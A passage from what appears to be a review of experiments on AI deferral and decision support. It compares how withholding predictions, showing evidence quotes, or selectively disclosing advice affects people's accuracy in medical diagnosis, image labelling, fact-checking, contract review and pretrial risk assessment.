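The researchers set the model's accuracy at 50% by picking equal numbers of pictures on which it was right and wrong, with and without animals. It was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred. If people reacted to right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, showing them the prediction alone would lower their accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points across all deferred pictures, compared with 1.8 in the sample. It would raise their accuracy if the model were right on more than about 63% of the pictures. The finding that predictions hurt accuracy is therefore fairly fragile, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that it would hold for other datasets or levels of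 expertise.

Showing the deferral status beside a wrong prediction kept accuracy near 50%, which prevented most of the harm from the prediction. People were still about 3 percentage points less accurate with both messages than with the status alone, perhaps because the warning made them distrust some correct predictions.

### Withholding one diagnosis out of three

A system can also withhold part of its advice on a case and show the rest. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine American states. About 70% were attending physicians, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, which is often caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some patients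 have more than one of these conditions, and some have none. The clinicians rated the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100 and decided whether to give the standard treatment for it.

A model had scored all three causes for each of 45 patients, making 135 predictions. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to select 28 predictions that were nearly all wrong, rather than building a deferral rule. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to determine the true diagnoses. The model's accuracy was 10% on the 28 selected predictions and 91% on the other 107.

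Each clinician first judged three patients without AI, then six with it. A random half of the clinicians saw every prediction. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28 bad predictions, but still saw the scores for the patient's other conditions. Before starting, these clinicians had to pass a check that they understood the message. The correct answer was that the tool might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

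The table gives results from the paper's 2026 revision for the 28 diagnoses with bad predictions. It shows unnecessary treatments as a share of the decisions where the patient did not need the treatment, and missed treatments as a share of the decisions where the patient needed it.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
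| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing the bad predictions made clinicians significantly worse at both diagnosis and treatment. Withholding them brought diagnostic accuracy, the study's primary outcome, almost back to its level without AI. Treatment accuracy recovered less, but the difference between 55% and 62% is not statistically significant, while the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% is. Withholding the predictions therefore prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones.

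A real deferral rule would probably help less than this, because it would have to work without the true diagnoses. It would show some wrong predictions and hide more correct ones. Hiding a prediction that is right 60% of the time protects people much less than hiding one that is right 10% of the time.

The comparison with no AI is also weaker because the cases without AI always came first. Clinicians may have prescribed less readily as the survey went on, which would raise missed treatments in both groups. The other 107 diagnoses give some evidence against this, since missed treatments there fell slightly, from 15% to 13% in one group and 11% in the other. But the clinicians had mostly correct predictions for those diagnoses, which could have hidden such a trend. The order does not affect the comparison between the two groups with AI, where the share of missed treatments was practically the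 same.

### Why a withheld score might count as a "no"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had passed the check. A blank is easy to read that way in a list of three scores where a low number means "unlikely". This reading should produce fewer positive answers, both right and wrong. The diagnoses fit that prediction, with false positives falling from 28% to 21% and missed diagnoses rising from 39% to 46%, though neither change was significant. The treatments fit less well, because clinicians missed more of the necessary ones without giving fewer unnecessary ones.

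Alternatively, the scores still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness, and may give less thought to pneumonia. She had to rate pneumonia, so she could not have forgotten it altogether, but she might have rated it lower. An experiment that withheld all three scores for some patients could separate these explanations. There would then be no visible scores to distract clinicians, but those who read a blank as "no" would still miss more diagnoses.

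Jabbour and colleagues also consider whether the message made clinicians think differently. They cite research suggesting that clinicians make more diagnostic mistakes when they reason slowly and analytically than when they rely on quick recognition. Bondi and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation, that expecting a hard case makes people more careful and therefore more accurate. Both studies have only weak evidence that thinking changed. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the average difficulty rating rose only from 1.17 without AI to 1.27 with predictions withheld, on a four-point scale, and clinicians with withheld predictions took a median of 20 minutes for the whole survey, compared with 19 for the other group. Slower reasoning also does not explain why the additional treatment mistakes were omissions.

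The subgroup results are weak evidence that the problem is poor understanding. Among the 78 clinicians who had used AI in their practice, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37% when the system withheld predictions. Among the other 181, they rose from 30% to 43%. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. The difference would fit their suggestion that clinicians need more training with the tool than a few screens of instructions.

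### The mix of cases that people expect

Deferral also changes which cases a person sees, regardless of the message. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave people only the contract questions that the model had got wrong. The participants scored 34.2% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and incorrect answers. This was far below the score of people working alone in an earlier, small test. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues warn that such cases are probably unusual compared with the rest of the data.

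The mix of right answers among deferred cases can also differ from the mix among all cases, because a model trained on few examples of something is unsure about it and defers it. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, applied three deferral rules to chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but when the rules deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax. The researchers then removed most examples of one type of galaxy from the training data for a model that sorts telescope images. That type's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the rules and to 67% under the third.

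To test how people handle such a mix, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants to classify 150 deferred galaxies as smooth or not smooth. The proportion of smooth galaxies was 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group. All participants read that an AI model had selected these images for a person to classify, but none learned the proportion or received feedback. In the table, the figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

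| Share of smooth galaxies | Right on smooth ones | Right on the others | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | about 65% | 66% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |

People in the lopsided groups did worse on the galaxy type they saw most, so their overall accuracy was 9 or 10 points lower than in the balanced group. The average of the two types' accuracies changed much less, which suggests that people could still tell the types apart but changed how readily they chose each one.

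This is the reverse of the *prevalence effect*, a well-known problem in airport screening and mammography, where people who rarely see a target tend to miss it when it appears. Pesenti and colleagues think their result is closer to the *test-taker's effect*, in which a student who has answered "B" five times in a row starts to doubt the next "B" because exam answers are usually mixed. As evidence, they show that when participants in the lopsided groups switched answers, the switch was more often wrong if it followed a long run of identical answers.

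That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the pattern could appear even if people paid no attention to their earlier answers. In a lopsided group, a long run of the same answer usually consists of the common answer, so the switch that ends it is usually to the rare answer and usually wrong. The accuracies in the table are better evidence, and imply that people called 39% of the galaxies smooth when 10% were, and 57% when 90% were. If they had judged each image as the balanced group did, the figures would have been about 27% and 67%, so people in both lopsided groups shifted their answers toward an even split.

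A radiologist may react differently, because she knows from experience how rare cancer is. But her experience comes from ordinary screening, and the cases deferred to her may be a very different mix. Pesenti and colleagues propose warning people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test such a warning. Telling people that "most of these images may be of one type" would warn them not to expect an even split. Giving them a figure from recent checked cases would also let them know what to expect.

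### What the results imply for wording

The experiments by Bondi and colleagues and by Jabbour and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Both found that hiding a bad prediction is better than showing it by itself. They differ on whether showing the deferral status is better than no message, but they measured different things. Bondi and colleagues report overall accuracy and do not say whether the status led people to miss more animals or to see animals that weren't there, so their average could hide a shift like the one among the clinicians. In the clinical experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, overall diagnostic accuracy was almost the same without AI as with predictions withheld.

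The word "defer" also meant something different in each display. In the wildlife task, each picture had one question, and "AI model deferred" did not favor either answer. The clinicians saw "the model defers to you" beside numbers for two other conditions, where a missing number is easier to mistake for a low score. The wildlife participants could also look again and find an animal they had missed, whereas a clinician who rereads a patient's history may find nothing new.

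For a single yes-or-no question, these results favor a short statement that the model deferred, without its prediction, at least when the prediction is little better than a guess. If the system gives several answers and withholds one, the message should probably say that the question is still open, for example "No estimate for pneumonia; this does not make pneumonia less likely." That wording is untested, and the clinicians had already read a similar explanation before they started. Repeating it beside each withheld score might work better, because they would see it while deciding.

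The wording may also affect how people treat the advice they do receive. In an experiment reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions. Some received AI advice on every decision. Others received it on only some decisions and knew that the system advised selectively. The researchers chose at random which decisions came without advice and kept the quality of the advice the same. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice when it was selective, while the others tended to accept less.

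Wolczynski and colleagues argue that selective advice saves confident people the effort of repeatedly comparing it with their own judgment, while less confident people lose help they were counting on. They also point out that how people interpret missing advice depends on the reason they have been given for it. "The system gives advice only when it can add something" and "the system could not work this one out" could both explain why advice is missing, but the experiment did not compare them. Among the clinicians, at least, withholding some predictions did not discourage them from using the rest. On the 107 diagnoses with mostly correct predictions, treatment accuracy was 83% for clinicians who had some predictions withheld, 81% for those who saw every prediction, and 76% without AI.

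None of these experiments gave people a reason for deferring a particular case, such as a blurred image or a missing test result. Bondi and colleagues suggest testing more detailed information about the model's uncertainty. For the picture of the distant animal, a message could say that the model is unsure about something near the horizon, which would also show the person where to look.

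## Experiments on giving evidence or guidance with a deferred case

Knowing that the model deferred a case may make people examine it more carefully, but it doesn't help them work out where to look. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) include this point in a broader criticism of deferral in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*. They argue that people tend to anchor on the model's answer when it gives one, and get no help with the hard cases it defers.

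Anchoring matters only if someone reviews the model's answers, and nobody does under strict deferral. The lack of help is the more serious problem, but its seriousness depends on the deferral rule. Unaided people did well in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, where the system gave them pictures that suited them, but not in Bondi and colleagues' experiment, where it deferred the cases the model was unsure about.

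### Learning to guide

Banerjee and colleagues proposed *learning to guide*, in which the person decides every case and the model supplies guidance instead of an answer. For a chest X-ray, the guidance is a short description of whatever in the image bears on the diagnosis. A model that writes ordinary radiology reports may spend its words on details that don't affect the decision, so they designed a training method, SLOG, to correct this. Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, describe the full version:

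1. A *vision-language model*, which takes an image and produces text, writes guidance for a sample of scans.
2. Someone decides each case with the guidance, and the researchers rate the decision, for example by comparing it with the correct diagnosis.
3. A second model learns to predict these ratings from the scan and the text.
4. The researchers train the first model further, so that its guidance gets higher predicted ratings.

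The last step minimizes

$$L_{\text{text}} - \lambda\,\bar{q},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is a penalty for text that departs from real radiology reports, $\bar{q}$ is the average predicted rating, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Without the first term, the model could learn phrases that earn high predicted ratings but have nothing to do with the scan. The second model keeps the cost down, because doctors' ratings are expensive and SLOG needs them for only a small part of the data (10% of the training scans in the main test).

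Hardly any doctors took part in the tests. The 2023 paper tested only whether a model could predict the ratings, and computed those ratings from old radiology reports by adding a point for each condition present and subtracting one for each condition absent. In the main test of the 2024 paper, software was used in place of a doctor. The baseline was the same report-writing model, trained for just as long but without the rating term. Across three models, SLOG raised F1 by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points, from baseline values between 31% and 33%.

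One pulmonologist with three years of experience then judged 55 cases, using guidance from SLOG and from the comparison model in random order without knowing which was which. With SLOG's guidance, the doctor correctly identified 46 of the 100 labels that applied to these patients, compared with 36 with the other guidance, but also assigned more wrong labels, 143 compared with 108. About three quarters of the assigned labels were wrong with either kind of guidance. The doctor never judged the cases without guidance, so the experiment doesn't show whether guidance helped at all.

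Two later systems skip the extra training and instruct an existing model to write the guidance. In *MedGellan* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2025), one language model summarizes a patient's admission note and radiology report, and another plays a physician who sees only the summary. The simulated physicians' F1 was higher with the summary than with the original documents. However, three of the four simulated physicians did worse on broad diagnoses with both original documents than with the admission note alone. A real physician would be unlikely to do worse with an extra report, so the summaries may have made up for a weakness that physicians don't have.

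The other system, ConfGuide, gives reasons for and against each condition that an image model flags. Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance*, choose how many conditions to flag with a method called *conformal risk control*. It uses past cases to set the flagging threshold so that, on average, the list omits no more than a chosen share of a patient's true conditions. They set this limit at 45%, and the lists in the test omitted 43%. The decision-maker could not add the omitted conditions back.

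Two language models again stood in for the doctor. The arguments raised the first model's F1 from 47.1% to 50.8% and the second's from 42.3% to 48.9%, mostly because the simulated doctors rejected more false flags, but they also rejected correct ones. Of 78 patients with fluid in the lungs (edema), the first simulated doctor identified 63 without the arguments and 31 with them. Two clinicians also tried the system on 15 decisions each, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for them and calls for a larger study.

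### Reasons for and against an uncertain diagnosis

Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, point out that learning to guide loses the main practical benefit of deferral, because a doctor has to read every case. They propose *guided deferral*, in which a language model decides most cases by itself and attaches guidance to the ones it defers.

Their model reads written reports of spinal MRI scans and looks for three kinds of narrowing at six levels of the lower spine. For each kind at each level, it gives the top reasons for and against the condition being present, a conclusion and a probability. In one example, the reason for is that the report describes a narrowed opening that presses on a nerve, and the reason against is that the report never names the condition at that level. The model puts the probability at 60%. A reader can check both reasons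 against the report, which Fok and Weld consider essential.

The system also uses a small separate classifier to compute a probability, $p$, from the model's internal activity. The system's confidence is $2\,|p - 0.5|$, and it defers the cases where its confidence is lowest. For the pilot study, Strong and colleagues used the classifier's probability to select the 30 most uncertain of 540 test questions. The participants were 20 researchers with a biomedical background but no specialist knowledge of spinal disorders. Each participant read a report and answered a yes-or-no question about it. Participants whose answer matched the model's moved on to the next question, while the others saw the guidance and could change their answer.

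All 20 participants were more accurate after the guidance than before it, and on average they ended up more accurate than the model. They also changed their answers more often when the model was right than when it was wrong, which a person needs to do to benefit from a model's answer.

The gain is hard to interpret because participants see guidance only on questions where they and the model disagree. In an invented example, a participant and the model are both right on 15 of the 30 questions, only she is right on 5, only the model is right on 6, and they give the same wrong answer on 4. She starts with 20 correct answers, and perfect use of the guidance on the 11 disagreements would bring her to 26. She gets no guidance on the 4 shared mistakes, though a good reason against the common answer might have helped her there. She also cannot lose any of the 15 answers they both got right. In the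 full system she would see guidance on every case, and a persuasive reason against the right answer might change her mind on some of those 15.

She could also gain a little without reading the reasons. Guidance appears only when the model disagrees, so she can infer the model's answer from seeing it. If she switched on a coin flip each time, she would end with 20.5 correct answers on average, and she might do considerably better by switching only where she had been unsure. The pilot had no second group that saw only "the model disagrees, 60%", so it could not measure how much the reasons added. Its participants also had much to learn about the spine, and a spinal radiologist would probably gain less.

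### Contract claims

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues studied both ways of sharing the work on the same task. Participants with legal or administrative training decided whether a non-disclosure agreement supported, contradicted or didn't mention a claim. The model, Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters, dates from 2022 and got about 90% of the test claims right. Much stronger models now exist, so the results that depend on the model's ability are mainly of historical interest.

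In the first study, people decided every claim. They had seven minutes for each one and could reveal the model's prediction only after a delay meant to make them think first. They revealed it just over half the time. The table compares five groups of about 35 to 40 people, who each decided up to six claims.

| What participants had | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong | F1 points behind the model |
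|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | 76% | 28% | 17.0 |
| The same, plus a job role to play and a "don't know" option | 77% | 14% | 18.5 |
| The same, plus feedback after each claim | 84% | 27% | 10.7 |
| Feedback and highlighted words | 87% | 15% | 9.6 |
| Feedback and influential training examples | 86% | 15% | 10.0 |

All the groups did worse than the model alone. Feedback helped most, and explanations narrowed the gap by only about another point. People given explanations were also right less often when the model was wrong (15%, compared with 27%). This looks like overreliance, but it could be chance, because the model's error rate implies perhaps 25 to 30 such answers per group.

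In the second study, people were to decide only the deferred cases, so the study needed a rule for choosing which cases to defer. The model's confidence could not serve as that rule because it did not correlate with accuracy. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore gave language models the claim, the contract and the prediction, and had them judge whether the prediction was wrong. The best rule, a specially trained GPT-3.5, caught 30% of the wrong predictions. GPT-4o, given 30 examples, caught 17.5%, or 15% if it also received the highlighted words. Llama 2 caught 10% without the highlights and 5% with them. The test set had about 40 wrong predictions, so the differences between results with and without highlights amount to one or two cases. The highlights showed no benefit, but the test was too small to show that they did harm.

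Since no rule worked, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues imitated a perfect one by giving people only claims the model had got wrong. Of the 43 participants, 23 saw highlighted words and 20 saw influential training examples. They read beforehand that the AI had most likely mislabeled these claims. They made 73 decisions in total and rated the explanations' effect on those decisions as slight to moderate.

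According to participants' comments, they used the highlights more often to find the relevant passage in a long contract than to study the model's faulty reasoning and avoid repeating it. The researchers had expected the second use. The model had often found the right clause but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suggest telling people this instead of warning them that the reasoning is probably flawed. They also suggest a comparison with highlights that mark contract words appearing in the claim, without using a model. If these worked as well, the benefit would come from faster searching and not from insight into the prediction. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that the highlights made people more accurate.

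#### The projected team score

Despite people's F1 of only 34.2% on these decisions, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues project that a team with a perfect deferral rule would do well. The model was wrong on 237 of 2,091 test claims, or 11.3%. If it decided the rest and people scored 34.2% on the 237, the team would reach

$$0.887 \times 100\% + 0.113 \times 34.2\% = 92.6\%.$$

At the first study's average of 212 seconds per claim, people would need 14 hours for the 237 claims, compared with 123 hours for the full set.

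The 92.6% depends almost entirely on the assumption that the rule recognizes every correct prediction. The calculation also treats an F1 score as a share of correct answers. If the rule caught only 30% of the model's mistakes, as the best real rule did, and never deferred a correct prediction, the same calculation would give 89.8%, about one point more than the model alone. The estimate of 14 hours is also optimistic. It would double if the rule sent people one correct prediction for each wrong one, and claims that the model gets wrong may take longer than average.

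The 34.2% has a different problem, which is that many of the labels used as correct answers were wrong. After several participants objected to the feedback, one of the researchers rechecked 29 cases and changed the label on 11. With the new labels, people's F1 on the 29 cases rose from 34.9% to 79.4% and the model's from 0% to 27.3%. The recheck favored the participants, because the researcher changed a label only if a participant had disputed it and the researcher agreed with their reasoning. Nobody looked for cases where a participant had agreed with a wrong label.

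Wrong labels are likely to be common among a model's apparent mistakes. Suppose 40 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the model is truly right 90% of the time. It will be right on about 36 of the mislabeled cases, which will count as mistakes, and truly wrong on about 96 of the others. More than a quarter of its apparent mistakes are then label errors. Anyone who tests people on deferred cases should recheck the labels of those cases first, since an error rate that hardly matters across the whole dataset can distort the results on the deferred cases.

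### Evidence without a verdict

In a newer and much larger experiment, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) varied the help that people received after a real confidence-based deferral rule had picked the cases. Participants checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were true. The researchers are interested in these checks because developers use them to train and test AI systems, and the checks get harder as the systems improve.

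Their fact-checking model splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotes, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured the model's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict. On 1,918 sentences, the model's majority verdict was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of about five people recruited online.

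The model's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 of these sentences. On those, the model was right 60.5% of the time, while the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these 280 to people and the rest to the model gave a team accuracy of 89.3%, so the team achieved complementary performance without any assistance. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain of 1.6 points may be slightly too high.

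They then gave each of ten separate groups, averaging 72 people, a different version of the display. One group saw nothing from the model. The others saw combinations of search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The table shows the average accuracy of individuals on the 280 sentences. The "about 45%" is calculated from the other figures.

| Shown to the person | All 280 | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
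|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

People who saw the full display corrected about half of the mistakes they would otherwise have made when the model was right, but lost about 27% of their right answers when it was wrong. They were therefore 1.9 times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. The ratio had to exceed 1.4 on these sentences for the display to help, so the gain was small, and it was not statistically significant. People who saw quotes without a verdict corrected fewer mistakes (28%) but lost no right answers on average, for a total gain of 6 points.

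Of the nine displays that Jain and colleagues compared with the unaided group, only the quotes raised overall accuracy significantly (*p* = 0.023). The evidence is weaker than this *p*-value suggests, because a standard correction for nine comparisons would require about 0.006. The difference between the quotes and the full display was not significant. There is much stronger evidence that the full display did harm when the verdict was wrong (*p* < 0.001).

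Search results without selected quotes made no difference (68.7%), and people could already search the web themselves, so access to search results doesn't explain the gain. It seems to have helped that the model picked out the relevant lines from many pages. This agrees with the comments from the contract study, where people used highlights to find the right clause. In both tasks, the evidence could still be useful when the model's verdict was wrong.

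The form of the evidence probably matters as well. A program checked that each quote appeared word for word in the search results, so the model could not invent one, though it could still choose a misleading or irrelevant one. Written reasons like those in ConfGuide have no such safeguard. If the model describes an opacity that isn't in the X-ray, the reader has to catch the error without help.

#### What practice does to the benefit

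To measure the effect on the team, Jain and colleagues tested the display with quotes again on 264 people, collecting enough answers to take a majority vote on each sentence. The votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the team's accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people were unaided.

Part of that two-point difference may come from practice, because people from all the earlier rounds could take part again, while the unaided votes came from the first round. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and the team with unaided people reached 90.3% even though each sentence had fewer votes. The improvement could reflect learning, or weaker participants may have dropped out.

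In this later round, the quotes no longer significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. The full display, with verdicts and confidence, made people significantly less accurate than they were with no help. This fits the theory, since people who have improved have more right answers to lose by following the verdict.

Jain and colleagues also offered some groups a bonus, equal to their hourly pay, for getting at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus did not stop people from following wrong verdicts. Among people offered the bonus, those with quotes scored 72.4% and those without scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

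This result may not apply to deferral in a hospital or a bank, because the people who receive deferred cases there do the work every day and resemble the practiced participants more than the new ones. Quotes might still help them if the evidence takes long to find, as in a thick patient file, but the benefit might be saved time rather than better accuracy. The fact-checking experiment was not designed to measure time saved.

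### Evidence for each possible answer

Jain and colleagues consider their results consistent with *evaluative AI*, which Miller proposed in 2023. In this approach, the person considers several hypotheses, and the system supplies the evidence for and against each but makes no recommendation.

The fact-checking experiment supports withholding the recommendation, but it is a weaker test of arranging evidence by hypothesis. A model selected the quotes while reaching a single verdict, and people saw them in one numbered list. The display closest to Miller's idea, which Jain and colleagues call a debate, showed people two complete outputs, one with the case for the sentence being accurate and one with the case against. Accuracy with this display was the lowest of the ten, at 64.9%, though not significantly below that of the unaided group. People did not follow wrong verdicts more often, but they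 also did not benefit from right ones.

That is not a fair test of Miller's proposal. Each output in the debate included a verdict, and the outputs together contained twice as much text as any other display. The model had also never been trained to argue against its own answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that many people stopped reading. The guidance in Strong and colleagues' pilot is closer in form to Miller's proposal, with one short reason on each side, but it ends with a probability that reveals which answer the model rates as more likely.

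Presenting both sides risks making a strong case and a weak one look evenly matched. To prevent this, ConfGuide's instructions tell the model not to invent arguments and to state plainly when it sees nothing in the image that supports a condition. The simulated doctor still rejected half of the edema cases it had previously identified. Real doctors might have recognized the weak arguments, but testing that would require a group that sees the same evidence without the arguments against the condition.

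## Experiments on when to give advice, and on teaching people when to take it

In the fact-checking experiment, each group saw one kind of display for all the sentences. But a set of quotes may help with one sentence and waste the reader's time on the next, and a wrong verdict does harm only if the reader would otherwise have been right. A system can therefore vary what it shows from case to case, or its designer can show the model's answer every time and teach people beforehand when to follow it. The experiments on both approaches mostly had people decide every case, so the cases were easier on the whole than those a model would hand over.

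### Showing information only where it should help

Giacchetta and colleagues call their method Learning to Selectively Disclose. It ranks cases by the value of information, which is the expected drop in the person's error when the system shows something extra. Suppose the system may do so on at most a share $B$ of cases, and let $q$ be the value that only the top share $B$ of cases reach. They prove that the best rule is to show the information when

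$$\mathrm{VoI}(x) \ge \max(0, q).$$

Suppose the system can show the information for at most 30 of 100 emails. If the information would help with 45, the system shows it for the 30 where it would help most. If it would help with only 20, the system shows it for just those 20.

To estimate the value, Giacchetta and colleagues compare people who saw the information with others who did not. For a task about spotting fraudulent emails, they used an earlier study that had randomly assigned 300 people to see either the email alone or the email with a model's prediction. They estimated the error in each group from the formula

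$$r_D(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, P(\text{person misses } y \mid x, y),$$

where $D$ is 1 if people see the prediction and 0 if they don't, and $y$ runs over the possible right answers.

In an invented example, an email has a 60% chance of being fraudulent. Without the model's prediction, people miss 40% of frauds like this one and wrongly suspect 10% of similar honest emails, so their expected error is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 28%. With the prediction, they miss 20% and wrongly suspect 25%, so their expected error is 22%. The value of showing the prediction is therefore 6 percentage points, even though it makes people worse at judging honest emails.

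On the stored answers, people got about 79% of emails right alone and 76% when they always saw the prediction. Showing it under a limit of 30% brought accuracy to about 81%. A simpler rule, which showed the prediction on the emails hardest to classify, never did better than showing nothing. Deferring cases by a confidence threshold also selects hard cases, and the available help may not be useful on them.

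In the second task, people identified objects in distorted pictures, choosing from 16 labels. They could be shown a list of the labels that the model rated as plausible, usually only one or two. These lists were nearly always useful. Accuracy was 77% without them, 85% when every picture came with one, and 86% when the system could show them for up to 90% of pictures.

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran both tasks with new people. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 272 for the emails and 273 for the pictures. Each person judged 20 items. About half could request help, up to 6 or 14 times depending on the group. For the others, the system determined when to show help, under limits of 30% or 70%.

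| | Person requests help | System decides |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures: right answers | 77% | 80% |
| Pictures: followed the help | 93% | 91% |
| Emails: right answers | 83% | 82% |
| Emails: followed the help | 96% | 85% |

The system's choices made people significantly more accurate on the pictures but not on the emails. The gain may have come from more help rather than better-chosen help, because the system showed its list for 14 pictures, while people who could ask 14 times asked only 6 times on average. Participants also had a reason to ask less often, because the researchers broke ties for a £5 bonus in favor of whoever had made fewer requests.

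People and the system also chose different cases. Under the lower limit, the system would have chosen 31% of the emails on which people requested help, compared with 25% if people had made their requests at random. For the pictures, the figures were 40% and 30%. Neither study included a group that never received help or a group that always received it, so they can't show that selective help is better than no help or constant help.

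Applying the result to deferred cases is harder still. The system's predictions were right about 94% of the time on the emails for which it would show them. A good deferral rule would probably have let the model decide many of those emails, leaving people with cases where its advice was less useful.

### Showing a risk score only when it should beat the person's own

Noti and Chen's pretrial system uses a rule to show the algorithm's estimate only when it is likely to be more accurate than the person's first guess. They trained the rule on 6,250 earlier estimates and tested it in an experiment with 1,096 people recruited online. Each person assessed 50 defendants, estimating the risk that each would break the terms of their release.

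The table compares this rule with four alternatives. The score is 1 minus the squared difference between the final estimate and what happened, so higher is better. The last column gives the share of advice that people adopted exactly, counting only advice that differed from their first estimate.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Advice adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | |
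| On a random third of cases or so | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the trained rule expected it to be better | 0.781 | 74% |
| Only when it really was better | 0.825 | 72% |

The trained rule did better than constant advice by a small but statistically significant margin. It chose correctly whether to show advice in 74% of cases, and the last row shows how much a perfect rule could add. People with the trained rule did slightly worse on this measure than the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80. They did better than the algorithm on a second measure, which does not square the errors.

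The trained rule raised people's scores but did not reduce every kind of mistake. When Noti and Chen counted estimates above 30% as "high risk", people with the trained rule wrongly gave that label to 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. A court that worried mainly about missed risks might prefer constant advice.

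Constant advice also led people to almost stop estimating a risk of zero, an estimate the algorithm never gave. Without advice, people chose zero about a tenth of the time and were more accurate than usual when they did. People with the trained rule kept choosing zero. Deferral depends on people being good at something the model is bad at, so advice that teaches them to imitate the model could gradually remove the reason for deferring to them.

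The two methods also predict different things. Noti and Chen trained their rule to recognize when the algorithm's estimate was better than the person's, while Giacchetta and colleagues estimate whether seeing the information would improve the person's final answer. The two can differ because people may not adopt better advice. Even when all the advice was better than their own first estimate, Noti and Chen's participants adopted it exactly only 72% of the time.

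### Whether people follow advice they did not ask for

In the email study, people followed the prediction 85% of the time when it appeared unasked and 96% of the time when they had requested it. They also reported less trust in the system when predictions appeared unasked (3.0 versus 3.3 on a five-point scale). Giacchetta and colleagues calculated that people's accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82% if they had always followed the advice the system showed them. The researchers suggest that people value help more when they have chosen it.

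A simpler explanation is that people probably ask for help when they are unsure, and unsure people follow advice more readily. Giacchetta and colleagues compared only emails that the system would have selected, but of these they could count only those on which a person had asked for help. A fairer test would compare people who were equally unsure before they saw the advice. The picture study found no significant difference, and the researchers say that neither study establishes how lower adherence affects accuracy.

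Noti and Chen's results show that people can follow unrequested advice closely. None of their participants could request advice, but those who saw it at random times adopted it more than twice as often as those who always saw it. Within the random group, people who saw less advice adopted more of what they saw (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a *scarcity effect*. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the groups. People who always saw the advice began to make first estimates closer to the algorithm's, so they may have had less reason to change them.

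Relying more on advice helps only if the system chooses well when to give it. The group given advice at random adopted more of it than the group given constant advice, but scored lower. On cases where the person is usually right and the model often wrong, a rare piece of bad advice could do more harm than constant advice that people have learned to discount.

The way a system is described may also affect whether people accept its advice. In the finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, confident people accepted more advice when it was selective. But the instructions for the selective version said that this approach had been shown to improve the quality of advice and lead to better decisions, so some of the extra acceptance may have come from that endorsement rather than from the advice being rare.

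When the system in the studies by Giacchetta and colleagues gave no advice, it displayed a message that it had "determined that assistance is not required" for the item. People could easily take this to mean that the item is simple, but the system also withholds its prediction when it estimates that the prediction would mislead them, which can happen on a difficult email. The message could therefore make people look less carefully, whereas "AI model deferred" in the wildlife experiment may have made them look harder.

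Unrequested advice can also affect whether people answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 853 people in which advice appeared automatically. With AI advice, people were much less likely to decline to answer, whether or not money was at stake. The results were largely the same as in an earlier, similar experiment in which people had to request the advice. On a deferred case, "I don't know" may be the best response, because it can lead to another test or a second opinion.

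### Learning which explanation to show

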